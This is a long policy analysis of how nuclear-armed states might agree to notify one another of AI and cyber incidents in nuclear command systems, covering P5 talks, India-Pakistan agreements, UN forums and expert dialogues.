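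A message about a stray program removes uncertainty about only one event. A pledge not to attack certain networks involves strategy more directly, because the parties have to say which networks it protects. If Washington listed its most important satellites and cables, it would show adversaries what it most fears losing. It might also imply that anything missing from the list was a fair target. A general phrase such as "nuclear command systems" avoids the list but leaves unclear whether the pledge covers satellites that also serve conventional forces.

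Secrecy about AI in nuclear command systems (NC3) mainly affects incident notifications. A government that reported a failure in its AI warning classifier would reveal that the classifier existed, what it did and perhaps how to fool it. Because governments hide where they use AI, rivals cannot tell when one has failed to report an incident. A duty to notify based on how an event looks from outside, whatever its cause, partly avoids this problem because the sender need not mention AI.

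### Each government waits for another

Each government sets a condition for talks on nuclear limits that another refuses to meet first. The United States wants China to accept limits. According to Countryman, China, France and Britain are reluctant to negotiate until the United States and Russia have made further cuts. Russia says further cuts make sense only if the British and French arsenals are counted too.

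An incident clause avoids this circular dispute, since a state with a few hundred warheads can report a software fault as easily as one with thousands. But governments also link nuclear talks to disputes unrelated to warhead numbers. Washington broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine. China did not follow up its November 2023 nuclear talks with the United States, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. Both dialogues could have helped clear up misunderstandings, which were becoming more likely when the talks ended.

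Arms control is possible in tense times as well as calm ones, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks that covers more than the US-Russian experience. The United States and Russia kept exchanging missile-launch notifications during the war in Ukraine, long after Russia had stopped American inspections. Linkage seems to disrupt meetings and visits more than routine messages. That is encouraging for a notification duty, although continuing an old routine during a crisis is easier than starting a new one.

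### Too little transparency, or too much

Even if all five sincerely wanted a non-interference pledge, they might find no acceptable way to check it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain the problem with a model of two states. State B could build a new weapon, and state A wants to be sure it does not. Without a deal, B arms in secret, and A may respond by arming or attacking. A deal would let both states avoid arming and a possible attack, but B would be tempted to cheat.

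B keeps the deal if it expects to lose more by cheating than it gains. In a simplified form that ignores the discounting of future benefits, the condition is:

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ pG − k

Here p is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most that A can offer B for complying, and B loses it if A finds out about an attempt. G is what B gains from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. Because a success always becomes known, p also appears on the left.

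Suppose, as an invented example, that p is 20 per cent, S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. Cheating then brings B an average gain of 5, and the expected penalty is 2 + 8d. B complies only if d is at least 37.5 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

B can raise d by admitting inspectors, but they may also learn where B's command bunkers are or how few of its aircraft can fly. If A learns enough, it would do better to attack than to keep the deal. B therefore needs a ceiling on openness, which Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement. If the ceiling is 50 per cent in the example, any level of detection between 37.5 and 50 per cent will work. If it is 25 per cent, no level satisfies both sides, so there is no deal even though both want one.

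Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three periods that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces because he feared they would help the United States overthrow him, and Washington took his resistance as a sign of hidden weapons.

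The United States and the Soviet Union reconciled verification with military secrecy in 1987, when they agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. They had failed earlier in the decade, when the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. In the later talks, it proposed a sensor at a factory exit that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

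Such a sensor is hard to imagine for a cyber command, whose tools are secret and may look like ordinary software. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships. The gain from cheating on a non-interference pledge could also be huge, because access to NC3 might decide a war. If G is 50 in the example, A has to detect 87.5 per cent of attempts. A would rarely get that much confidence from searching its own networks. Inspecting B's cyber command might provide it, but would also expose B's operations against everyone else.

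A neutral inspector could in principle report only whether B had complied, but both sides would have to trust that no spies had joined the team. The United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspections in Iraq. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that better monitoring tools can also improve espionage. AI that helps a country find intruders in its own networks would raise d without any inspections, but AI that analysed another country's records would reveal more to the inspector and could lower the ceiling.

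### Does this apply to notifications?

A notification duty needs no inspectors, but the limit on openness still applies. Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a kind of monitoring, because readers can draw conclusions the sender did not intend.

The minimum is much lower for a notification duty, though, because a government cheats by staying silent about an accident, and that silence rarely changes the military balance. The model is about weapons, so the comparison is loose, but if G were only 5 in the example, B would comply without any monitoring. A government might still stay silent to avoid embarrassment, but the other side would not need inspections to protect itself from a surprise shift in power.

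Whether a report is too revealing depends on what the sender has to admit. If a state reports that one of its programs has strayed into a rival's ground station, the message is mostly about the rival's network. If it reports that its satellites have been showing false missiles since midnight, the rival learns that the sender's warning system is unreliable and how long the fault has lasted. In a crisis, the second message could encourage the attack that the clause is meant to help prevent. A government might sensibly accept a duty to send the first kind of message but not the second.

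### Why governments delay rules for new technology

States mostly regulate weapons that at least one of them already has. Canfil (2019), in *Controlling Tomorrow*, traces this partly to secrecy. A country that leads in a new technology hides its work so that rivals cannot copy it. The rivals hide theirs too, so the leader cannot tell how close they are and sees little reason to restrict itself while its lead seems long. By the time it learns that others have caught up, the technology is usually emerging or already in service. Canfil supports the argument with a formal model, case studies of weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and data on early agreements since 1850. Early rules appeal mainly to unusually far-sighted states that suspect their lead will be short.

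This fits military AI well, since the head of US Strategic Command expects whoever masters it first to gain a possibly existential advantage. But the argument applies more strongly to bans than to notifications, because a leading state can report accidents and still keep its lead. It may mainly affect how a notification duty is worded, since governments that do not know what their AI will do in five years will not want a fixed list of reportable faults.

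Perry World House considers the obstacles from new technology real but often overstated. Armed forces absorb AI slowly, so an agreement made now could stay relevant for years. Much of the technology is commercial and its testing standards are partly public, so an agreement could refer to them more easily than to a classified programme. These are good reasons to doubt that any agreement would soon be out of date. They do not resolve Canfil's objection, because a leading state that expects to stay ahead may refuse even an agreement that would last.

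### What better relations would change

If the war in Ukraine ended, and Washington and Beijing stopped cancelling talks because of disputes over Taiwan, linkage to other disputes would be a much smaller obstacle. The P5 could then probably agree to report stray programs in one another's networks and to answer questions about them, since none of their nuclear postures depends on leaving such accidents unexplained. China would be the hardest to persuade, because it relies most on secrecy and does not routinely exchange military notifications with the three Western governments.

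A non-interference pledge would still be hard to keep. Access to an opponent's command network is valuable even when relations are good, because a government cannot know how long they will stay that way. The pledge would also be as hard to verify as before. The P5 could sign one anyway, much as they declared in 2022 that none of their nuclear weapons were aimed at one another. But if they kept spying, the next intrusion one of them discovered would look like a deliberate breach of a nuclear promise.

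States are more likely to accept the narrower rule against AI attacking nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) without a human order, because their armed forces would keep their access to these systems. Nobody could verify this rule either, but cheating would bring a smaller advantage.

Better relations would do less to encourage countries to report problems with their own warning systems. The United States and Russia have been obliged since 1971 to notify each other of interference with those systems, whether relations were good or bad. A government whose satellites were failing would still have to decide, during the failure, whether a rival was friendly enough to be told.

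## Would a wider or a different forum do better?

An incident clause among the P5 would not cover a crisis between India and Pakistan, or between the United States and North Korea. Bringing the other four nuclear-armed states into the P5 talks would close that gap, but it would start an argument about whether they are entitled to nuclear weapons. Several UN bodies already include all nine countries without settling that question, but none combines the mandate, officials and record of agreement needed for an incident clause.

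### Why the other four are hard to invite

The P5 process is meant partly to reassure the NPT's other members. If the five invited India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, countries that joined and gave up the nuclear option might conclude that they would have been better off staying out.

China has a further reason to object. For *Reinvigorating South Asian Nuclear Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures*, Saalman and Topychkanov (2021) collected the views of experts from China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The Chinese experts largely opposed three-way nuclear talks with India and Pakistan because China would have to take sides and acknowledge both as nuclear-weapon states. Several Indian experts thought that measures in South Asia had little chance of long-term progress without China. A Russian expert argued that progress would remain difficult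 until other countries recognised India's and Pakistan's nuclear status. These are personal opinions from five years ago, but they describe a deadlock in which India wants China to take part in talks that China opposes because they would give India nuclear status.

Israel would end its policy of not acknowledging its arsenal if it signed a clause as a nuclear-armed state. Even attending a meeting of nuclear-armed states would come close to ending that policy.

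North Korea is the hardest case. Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* explains that other NPT members do not accept its withdrawal from the treaty as legally valid. In their view, inviting it to the talks would reward a country for breaking the treaty. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that Russia, however, objected at the May 2026 NPT Review Conference to a call for North Korea to give up its weapons, on the grounds that "this issue is closed". The conference president removed the passage, which upset Japan and South Korea. North Korea's UN ambassador said that outside rhetoric would not change the country's status as a nuclear-armed nation.

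Size is another problem. Nine countries form 36 pairs, compared with ten among the P5, and many of those pairs, such as Britain and Pakistan, are unlikely ever to suspect each other of a nuclear attack.

Adding only India and Pakistan is more realistic. *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies in South Asia* (Repussard, Wheeler and Cervasio, 2025) describes a dialogue in Istanbul in February 2025 where Indian and Pakistani experts and policymakers discussed this format, which they called "N-5 + 2". They suggested that the seven states could jointly affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the two Indian and two Pakistani experts who wrote up the dialogue thought the P5 were unlikely to lead on new technologies, because the Western and non-Western members distrust each other deeply.

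### What India and Pakistan already have

India and Pakistan have more nuclear agreements with each other than China has with the United States. Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) assesses the four main ones:

| Year | Measure | What it requires | Record by May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Ban on attacking nuclear installations | A list of sites every 1 January | Lists exchanged every year since 1992, but incomplete |
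| 2004 | Hotline between the foreign secretaries | No set duty to call | No known use in a crisis |
| 2005 | Notice of ballistic missile tests | At least three days' warning | Mostly kept, with gaps |
| 2007 | Agreement on nuclear-weapon accidents | Immediate notification | Never tested |

The missile test notices between India and Pakistan seem to have made a difference. During a military standoff in 2001 and 2002, Pakistan tested three types of missile in quick succession, which alarmed India and Western governments. The 2005 agreement requires notice of such tests and keeps launch sites at least 40 kilometres from the border. But India tested a submarine-launched missile in 2016 without notice, and the agreement does not cover cruise missiles.

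The 2007 agreement between India and Pakistan is the closest thing to an incident clause outside the P5. The *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires each country to immediately report a nuclear-weapon accident that could cause harmful fallout for both sides or create a risk of nuclear war. Each must also act in ways the other is less likely to misinterpret. They can send messages over the foreign secretaries' hotline or the line between their directors general of military operations, the senior officers who manage day-to-day contact between the two armies.

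Its wording fits AI failures badly. The duty applies only to accidents "relating to nuclear weapons", and a later sentence limits it to those that may result in a "transboundary release" with radiological or security consequences. A lawyer could argue that this covers software that wrongly reports an incoming missile, because the false report has security consequences, but the text more naturally refers to a release of radioactive material. It also doesn't mention interference with warning systems, which the US-Soviet agreement of 1971 does.

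Neither India nor Pakistan may pass on what it learns from a notification without the other's consent, except where the environment or public health and safety is at stake. This provision would be worth copying, because a similar rule among the P5 could ease Russia's likely fear that a report it sends to China would reach the United Kingdom. But the India-Pakistan rule would complicate a P5-plus format, because the two countries could not simply forward each other's notifications to the other members.

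The agreement between India and Pakistan runs for five years at a time. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced an extension to 2022 in *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017). The Stimson Center still counted the agreement among existing measures in 2024, but it is unclear whether the two governments formally extended it again.

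### A stray missile and a short war

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The Stimson Center quotes a description of this as the first time one nuclear power accidentally launched a missile into another's territory. Neither agreement clearly applied, since the missile was not ballistic and carried no nuclear weapon. India could still have used the hotline, but its foreign secretary did not call. Pakistan had to work out for itself whether the launch was deliberate. The launch happened in peacetime, and Pakistan did not retaliate.

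An autonomous drone that crossed the border because of a software error would fall into the same gap, which is another reason to base the duty to notify on what the other side sees.

In the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, the military hotline mattered more than any of the nuclear agreements. On 10 May, after four days of fighting, the two countries' directors general of military operations spoke by telephone and agreed to stop. The hotline helped end the fighting only once both governments wanted to end it. No accident with a nuclear weapon is publicly known to have happened during the conflict, so the 2007 duty to notify the other side of such accidents was not tested. The 1988 agreement mainly protects reactors, fuel plants and stores of radioactive material. It does not clearly cover air bases with a nuclear role, so India could strike such bases without plainly breaking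 it.

Pakistan's public position on new technologies is more open than India's. Dawn (2025) reports that in April 2025 General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, then Pakistan's most senior military officer, called on India to take reciprocal steps to reduce nuclear risk and said Pakistan was ready for dialogue on new military technologies. Pakistan also endorsed the 2026 A Coruña principles on military AI, but India did not. India has consistently dismissed Pakistan's wider proposals for nuclear restraint and says China is its main threat. It appears to have no detailed public position on how to handle AI or cyber incidents in nuclear systems.

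Unofficially, India and Pakistan are closer. According to Repussard and colleagues, the participants in Istanbul strongly agreed that removing people from nuclear command would be dangerous, and shared a concern about cyberattacks on command systems. One proposal was to extend the 1988 agreement with a promise not to use cyber weapons against the other side's ability to retaliate. The 1988 text already forbids "any action" aimed at damaging a nuclear installation, which could include a cyberattack, though its drafters were not thinking of one. Another proposal was to use the military hotline for worries about AI in nuclear decisions. Both would build on existing arrangements between the two countries, and neither would need the P5's permission.

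### Ways round the status problem

Governments can make the same promise separately, as all of the P5 have now done on human control, Russia most recently. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* quotes a Russian paper promising "decisive human involvement and judgment" in the field of nuclear weapons. The Russian sentence mentions technological progress but not AI, so it is vaguer than the others. India and Pakistan could publish their own promises, as the participants in Istanbul suggested, and nobody would have to invite or recognise either country.

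Parallel statements suit a non-interference pledge because each country can keep that promise alone. They work less well for a duty to notify, which needs someone at the other end to receive the message and reply. They also let each government choose its own wording, so the statements may have different loopholes.

Wording that avoids the word "nuclear" could bring in more countries. Israel, for example, could accept a clause protecting "missile-warning and military command networks" without confirming that it has nuclear weapons. But such a clause would cover many more networks than a nuclear one, and the P5's armed forces would be more reluctant to leave them all alone, so the wording is better suited to notifications than to a non-interference pledge.

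The UN Security Council could in principle bind all nine nuclear-armed states at once without giving any of them a new status. Some participants in Istanbul were interested in Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges every country to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of non-state groups. A similar resolution on new technologies could help prevent a third party from using faked recordings to draw India and Pakistan into a war, but the Indian and Pakistani participants disagreed on whether this was feasible. Such a resolution would also not address failures in governments' own systems, and any of the five permanent members could veto it.

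### What the Review Conference removed

The 2026 NPT Review Conference shows what happens to language on AI when nuclear-armed states negotiate it in front of other states. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft on 6 May that called for human control over nuclear weapons at all times. It also referred to measures against the risks from "interference in communications and command and control", according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reports that several countries wanted more on AI. The next draft, on 13 May, mentioned AI by name.

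The next version was the strongest. It urged the nuclear-weapon states to set up "notification and data exchange agreements" and to maintain human control. On 21 May a new draft dropped both. Elbahtimy (2026) compares the two texts in *One Day To Go* and finds that the later one asked the five states only to "explore voluntary measures". The May draft also replaced the passages on AI and human control with a suggestion to discuss the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies.

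The human control passage had broad support, including from the Non-Aligned Movement (a large group of mostly developing countries), South Korea and Switzerland. Sethi and Samudra report that Russia called it unnecessary, and they think the nuclear-armed states want to keep the issue as a bargaining chip. Or Russia may accept the principle, which it has stated in its own words, but not want other countries to review how it applies it.

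The whole document failed the next day, 22 May. Viet did not put it to a decision because the United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused to accept it, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). The AI text had already been removed by then, so the dispute over Iran was not the cause, but the text would have failed with the rest of the document if it had still been included.

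The conference's final draft would also have given each of the five its own session at future conferences to answer questions about its national report, with the UN's disarmament office collecting the questions in advance. A country could have used such a session to ask what happens when AI in a warning system fails. The United States tried to have these sessions adopted as a separate decision, but Russia, China and Iran blocked it, according to Chatham House.

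Flatoff and Kimball add that, despite their disputes, the five worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the drafts. When they meet with more than a hundred other countries, they share an interest in resisting demands. An incident clause first proposed in that setting is likely to look like one more demand. The schedule is also very slow for rules about software, with the next preparatory meeting in 2028 and the next conference in 2031.

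### The other official venues

Four other forums could take up the subject:

| Venue | Main task | Nuclear-armed participants | How it decides | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on Disarmament | Negotiating disarmament treaties | All nine | Consensus | Fissile material talks stalled since the mid-1990s |
| UN General Assembly | Recommendations on almost any subject | All nine | Majority vote | A 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command |
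| UN cyber mechanism | Voluntary cyber rules and contacts | All nine | Consensus | Eleven voluntary norms and a contact directory |
| Military AI summits | Voluntary principles | Varies | Each country chooses whether to endorse | Fewer endorsements in 2026 than in 2024 |

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has the right mandate and membership for these talks, but any of its 65 members can block a negotiation. It is a negotiating body, and India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are ordinary members, so nobody has to decide whether they are nuclear-weapon states. The participants in Istanbul suggested that the non-aligned members could use it to demand assurances from all nuclear-armed states that AI will never have launch authority. But a handful of members have prevented talks on fissile material from starting for about thirty years, and talks on AI would have to wait until that dispute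 is settled or become part of it.

A majority in the General Assembly can act against the wishes of the nuclear-armed states, as it did in 2025, when none of the P5 supported the resolution on AI in nuclear command. The Assembly is therefore useful for putting pressure on those states, but poorly suited to drafting a duty that only they can carry out.

Support for the summits on military AI has fallen. RSIS (2026) counted only 40 endorsements three weeks after the A Coruña summit, well below the 2024 figure, and doubted whether there would be another summit. Spain's Foreign Ministry now lists 45 in its *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), and France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom are the only nuclear-armed states among them. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, the principles call for countries to share information about how they oversee military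 AI "where consistent with national security". That exception would probably exclude almost everything about nuclear command.

### The UN's cyber contact directory

The UN's cyber talks have a better record. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said in July 2026 that governments had regularly reached consensus on the subject even when international relations were bad, according to the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. She was speaking at the first full session of the Global Mechanism, the permanent body that now hosts the talks. It meets every year and will review its work every five years. EU Cyber Direct's *The Permanent Turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* lists what the body inherited from earlier talks, including eleven voluntary norms and a worldwide directory of contact points.

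Under two of the norms, countries should not damage one another's critical infrastructure and should respond when a country whose infrastructure is under attack requests help. Together these resemble a weak incident clause, since they combine a promise not to interfere with an expectation of an answer. But governments usually apply the term "critical infrastructure" to civilian services such as hospitals and power grids, and an intruder who only reads data in a missile-warning network does not damage it.

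The directory gives each participating government someone in other participating countries to contact about a cyber incident. This could help pairs such as Britain and China, which have no known accident agreement. Russia also wants to improve the directory, according to *Substantive Work of the UN Global Mechanism Has Commenced* (2026), an account by NAIIS, a Russian association that attends the talks. Russia's interest is notable because many of its arms control positions depend on concessions by others.

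Listing a contact in a directory does not create a working crisis line. At the July session, according to a United Nations transcript, Vanuatu's delegate complained that the same few officials have to run several overlapping channels. The delegate argued that confidence comes from "the certainty of what happens when one is used", not from the number of channels. A nuclear-armed state has more staff than Vanuatu but faces the same uncertainty, because its contact may be a diplomat or a computer security engineer who has no authority to ask the armed forces what they were doing in a foreign satellite station. The directory could serve as a backup when the main line fails, or help two governments find out whom to call, but it should not be used for the first warning of a possible nuclear incident.

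The mechanism's working groups meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA. One of them, led jointly by Australia and Egypt, covers new threats to critical infrastructure. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* reports that some governments do not want the mechanism to duplicate other UN talks on AI. Some have also objected to the accreditation of outside organisations, and these objections could keep out technical experts. The infrastructure group could usefully discuss what an AI agent's owner should tell the victim of an intrusion, but it is unlikely to discuss missile warning.

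### Should a technical forum come first?

*The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues* (Rand, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) argues against starting AI talks in either the P5 process or the NPT meetings. Governments there tend to tie progress on one subject to progress on another. A country might refuse to discuss AI in its command system unless its rival first gave up missiles that threaten the country's forces. It could argue, with some logic, that it needs AI to speed up its decisions because those missiles leave it so little time. The two sides would then achieve nothing on AI and make an old dispute about missiles harder to settle.

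Rand proposes a separate group that includes technical experts, modelled on the group of government experts on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The group would develop a shared vocabulary and ways to test AI for particular uses, and later pass its results to the nuclear forums. Rand would start with narrow subjects, such as using AI to analyse satellite images for verification, and leave the more contentious subject of AI in nuclear command until later.

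Events since 2024 partly support this. Washington and Beijing quickly agreed on their incident channel after leaving chips out of the talks, while the NPT conference failed to adopt any of its text because of Iran. However, the Geneva group that Rand takes as a model has failed to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons. A separate forum can keep out disputes about Ukraine and Taiwan, but governments still have military reasons to keep definitions vague. Starting with satellite images could also delay discussion of the dangerous cases for years.

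The case for the P5 process is that officials who work on nuclear doctrine attend it. Engineers in a separate group could define an AI incident precisely, but they could not promise that a nuclear command would report one. The Arms Control Association thinks the five states could begin negotiating a binding declaration on human control and on good practice for AI in nuclear systems.

This case is weaker than it sounds. The P5 process brings together diplomats and policy officials, not the officers who run warning centres or the cyber commands whose tools might spread beyond their targets. Those people would have to carry out any duty to notify, and no existing forum brings them together from all five countries. China also told the Review Conference that it had "no interest" in the multilateral stability talks that Washington has proposed, for which the P5 is one possible setting. If Beijing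 comes to see AI as part of that American plan, it will have made the linkage Rand warns about.

The two approaches can run at the same time. The P5 don't need to wait for the technical group's definitions, just as the United States and China did not define an incident before agreeing on a channel. The group doesn't need a UN mandate either. The five governments could each send a few engineers and warning officers, and invite Indian and Pakistani specialists to some sessions. Attending a workshop on software testing is much easier to separate from nuclear status than joining the P5 talks.

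### Which venue for which clause

An agenda item on AI and cyber incidents belongs in the P5 process. The chair can propose it at the next meeting, and it does not require the consent of the 186 other NPT members. Meanwhile, the technical group can work on examples and definitions.

A paragraph in a joint statement would also come best from the five, because a promise about nuclear command systems is worth most when it comes from governments that have them. India and Pakistan could publish matching statements on the same day. The five do not need a Review Conference to issue a statement, and waiting for one would delay it until 2031.

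The governments that signed a bilateral agreement are best placed to extend it. India and Pakistan's 2007 agreement allows amendments, so the two countries could extend it to cover false warnings and cyber intrusions. If they used the same message format as the P5, the two systems would be compatible even if the groups stayed separate. A larger forum would add little here except publicity, which could do harm. An Indian military expert told Saalman and Topychkanov that both countries avoid formal statements because these attract criticism at home.

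A new agreement is the hardest to find a forum for. The Conference on Disarmament has the right members but would probably never start negotiating, and the General Assembly could adopt a text that the nuclear-armed states ignore. A small group of willing states could negotiate separately and then open the agreement to any country with missile-warning or long-range missile forces. They would lose the authority of a UN negotiation, but no single government could stop them by staying away.

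## What can unofficial talks achieve?

Experts who hold no government post can discuss how a nuclear command system might fail without committing their governments to anything. P5 experts did so repeatedly between 2022 and 2024, while their governments published nothing jointly on AI in nuclear command. Unofficial talks have produced definitions, crisis exercises and draft wording of the sort an incident clause would need. It is much harder to show that the talks changed any government's behavior, because most of the evidence comes from participants.

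### How Track II works

Talks between governments are Track I. Track II talks bring together academics, think-tank researchers, retired officers and others who do not speak for a government, though many of them used to. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials meet with outside experts. NTI's *Global Enterprise to Strengthen Nonproliferation and Disarmament* (2023) describes a meeting in this format in Geneva in June 2023, where officials from more than ten countries and a few outsiders discussed nuclear risk reduction. A serving official can say immediately that their ministry would never approve an idea, or take it back to their government the next day. But officials have a government position to defend, so everyone tends to speak more carefully.

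A think tank usually convenes the talks, raises the money, chooses the participants and writes the summary. Participants may normally repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The summary appears in the convenor's name, so no expert has to sign anything that their government might dislike.

Ideas from unofficial talks can reach officials before, during or long after a meeting. Convenors often consult diplomats beforehand, and participants often talk to their own ministries when they get home. Some participants have held high office, such as Colin Kahl, a Pentagon under secretary in the Biden administration who later led the American team in a dialogue with Chinese experts. Most of these exchanges are private, so influence is hard to prove even where it exists.

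### The Normandy P5 Initiative

The Strategic Foresight Group and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) set up the Normandy P5 Initiative so that experts from the five countries could discuss nuclear war. The initiative is named after a 2019 peace manifesto by Nobel laureates and social thinkers. The Normandy region hosted the first roundtable, and the Future of Life Institute supported the work throughout.

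| Date | Place | Experts from | Attention to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Caen | China, France, UK, US | One danger among several |
| March 2023 | Geneva | All five | A particular focus, together with cyber |
| December 2023 | Geneva | All five | One session |
| June 2024 | Online | Not listed | The whole meeting |
| December 2024 | Geneva | All five | The whole meeting |

The convenors had planned the first roundtable for 2021, but the pandemic and then the invasion of Ukraine delayed it. The war made it impossible to invite Russians to Caen, according to Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on Global Security and Catastrophic Risks* (2022). The initiative was meant to keep people talking when governments could not, but it began without Russia, the country that mattered most at the time. Russian experts did come to Geneva the following March, according to Strategic Foresight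 Group's *P5 Roundtable on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023).

Before the talks, the convenors met the Geneva disarmament envoys of all five countries in June and August 2022, including Li Song of China and Andrey Belousov of Russia, according to Strategic Foresight Group's *Consultations with P5 Disarmament Ambassadors* (2022). All the envoys wanted the official P5 dialogue to resume when circumstances allowed. The convenors concluded that officials might not discuss new technologies until they had dealt with doctrine and broader risks, so outsiders should start that discussion. The official record since then suggests they were right about the officials.

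At first, the experts discussed AI alongside older ideas such as taking warheads off alert and giving notice of missile launches. They held a separate session on AI in December 2023. GCSP's *P5 Experts’ Roundtable on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023) lists their concerns, including manipulated warning systems and several AI systems working against one another. The experts asked the five governments to put AI on the official agenda, starting at working level. The session went so well that the convenors devoted all of 2024 to the subject.

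The online meeting in June 2024 produced the frankest summary. According to GCSP's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), the experts thought the five governments avoided the subject out of secrecy and competition, because they believed the technology was immature, or because they denied there was any risk. No government would say this publicly. The experts expected limits on AI in nuclear systems to be very difficult in the current climate, but they thought a joint declaration on human responsibility was achievable because all five had already said something similar, alone or in a group of three. This was a generous reading of those statements, since the United States had publicly asked China and Russia to make such a promise only a month earlier.

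The same summary leaves a disagreement unresolved. Many experts insisted that AI could not be discussed apart from cyber and space security, yet the declaration was considered achievable only if governments kept it separate from other issues. Both positions are defensible, but a diplomat acting on the advice would have to choose between them.

The two convenors of the December 2024 roundtable each produced an account of it, and the accounts differ on important points. GCSP's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025) reports the observation that neural networks should not be used in military systems at all. It would accept simpler, rules-based software for decision support if officers had other sources to compare it with. Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) calls for a second source where "probabilistic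 AI" helps to detect threats, which assumes that militaries may use such systems. GCSP calls transparency critical, while Strategic Foresight Group calls it ideal but hard to implement, because it would need verification that does not look practical soon.

GCSP warns that participants expressed "several conflicting views" and that its text is not a consensus document. Neither account identifies who disagreed with whom, so a reader can't tell whether the Chinese and American experts disagreed about neural networks or one engineer disagreed with everyone else. This anonymity protects the participants, but it withholds the information a negotiator would most want.

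The framework that the Strategic Foresight Group and the Future of Life Institute published in February 2025 shares several proposals with the roundtable summary, so the experts' discussion fed into a published text or at least ran alongside it. No joint P5 text has taken up these proposals. One of the two organizations had also paid for the talks. That is no reason to dismiss the framework, but officials should know that the funder has strong views on AI risk.

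### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run the best-known unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts on military AI since October 2019. The South China Morning Post names the original leaders as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings. The two teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

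Participants in unofficial talks explained their methods in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a public webinar. They published nothing for the first few years, which reduced the pressure on them. They met in third countries and left time for dinners, so they already knew each other when the pandemic forced them online.

Before the early rounds, the American and Chinese sides exchanged memos on what each understood about a subject. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, thought the most useful memos were those on how AI fails. Either side may see little point in being careful if it believes the other's military does not understand these failures, and the memos made that excuse harder to use.

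The teams also worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, began with simple hypotheticals and later built games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team. In one type of game, a mistake involving AI threatened to escalate a conventional war, and Schneider wrote the scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had made it. The Chinese side also proposed some of the scenarios, and the differences between the two sides' choices showed what each feared most.

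The two teams of experts' longest task was writing a glossary of AI terms. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua said the P5's nuclear glossary had encouraged them, because if five governments could agree on nuclear terms, two teams of experts should be able to agree on AI terms. This may be the clearest case of the P5 process influencing work on AI.

The result is only partly a joint text. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) reports that the Chinese team had proposed 64 terms and the American team 42, and that they produced a "joint interpretation" of 25. But each side published its own list. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that, for the first six terms, the teams compared definitions from their own governments' agencies rather than trying to write common ones. Dong Ting, who joined the terminology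 group in 2023, found this more useful than forced agreement because it showed where the two sides perceived risks differently.

Some glossary entries come close to what an incident clause would need. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which the American team has since expanded, defines an "out of control AI-powered military crisis" in two ways. In the first, a technical failure sets off a chain reaction that governments cannot quickly stop. In the second, a government uses an AI-powered military system, on purpose or by accident, and governments can no longer tell which of their own actions will escalate the crisis or whether the other side means to escalate. The second version is the right starting point for a duty to notify because it concerns what people can know. But it would trigger notification too late, because governments need to hear about a stray program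 before they are that confused.

### Did the dialogue influence the leaders?

In April 2024 Brookings reported that the two teams shared an understanding that humans, not AI systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven months later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed nearly the same principle in Lima. Kahl told the webinar that the participants were proud of this. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped pay for the dialogue, went further and attributed the progress to the glossary.

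Neither named an official or document that had carried the idea from the experts to the presidents. Forrest's version is the weaker of the two, because the teams had reached their understanding on nuclear decisions before they published the glossary in August 2024. The Lima sentence also does not depend on any of the glossary's technical definitions.

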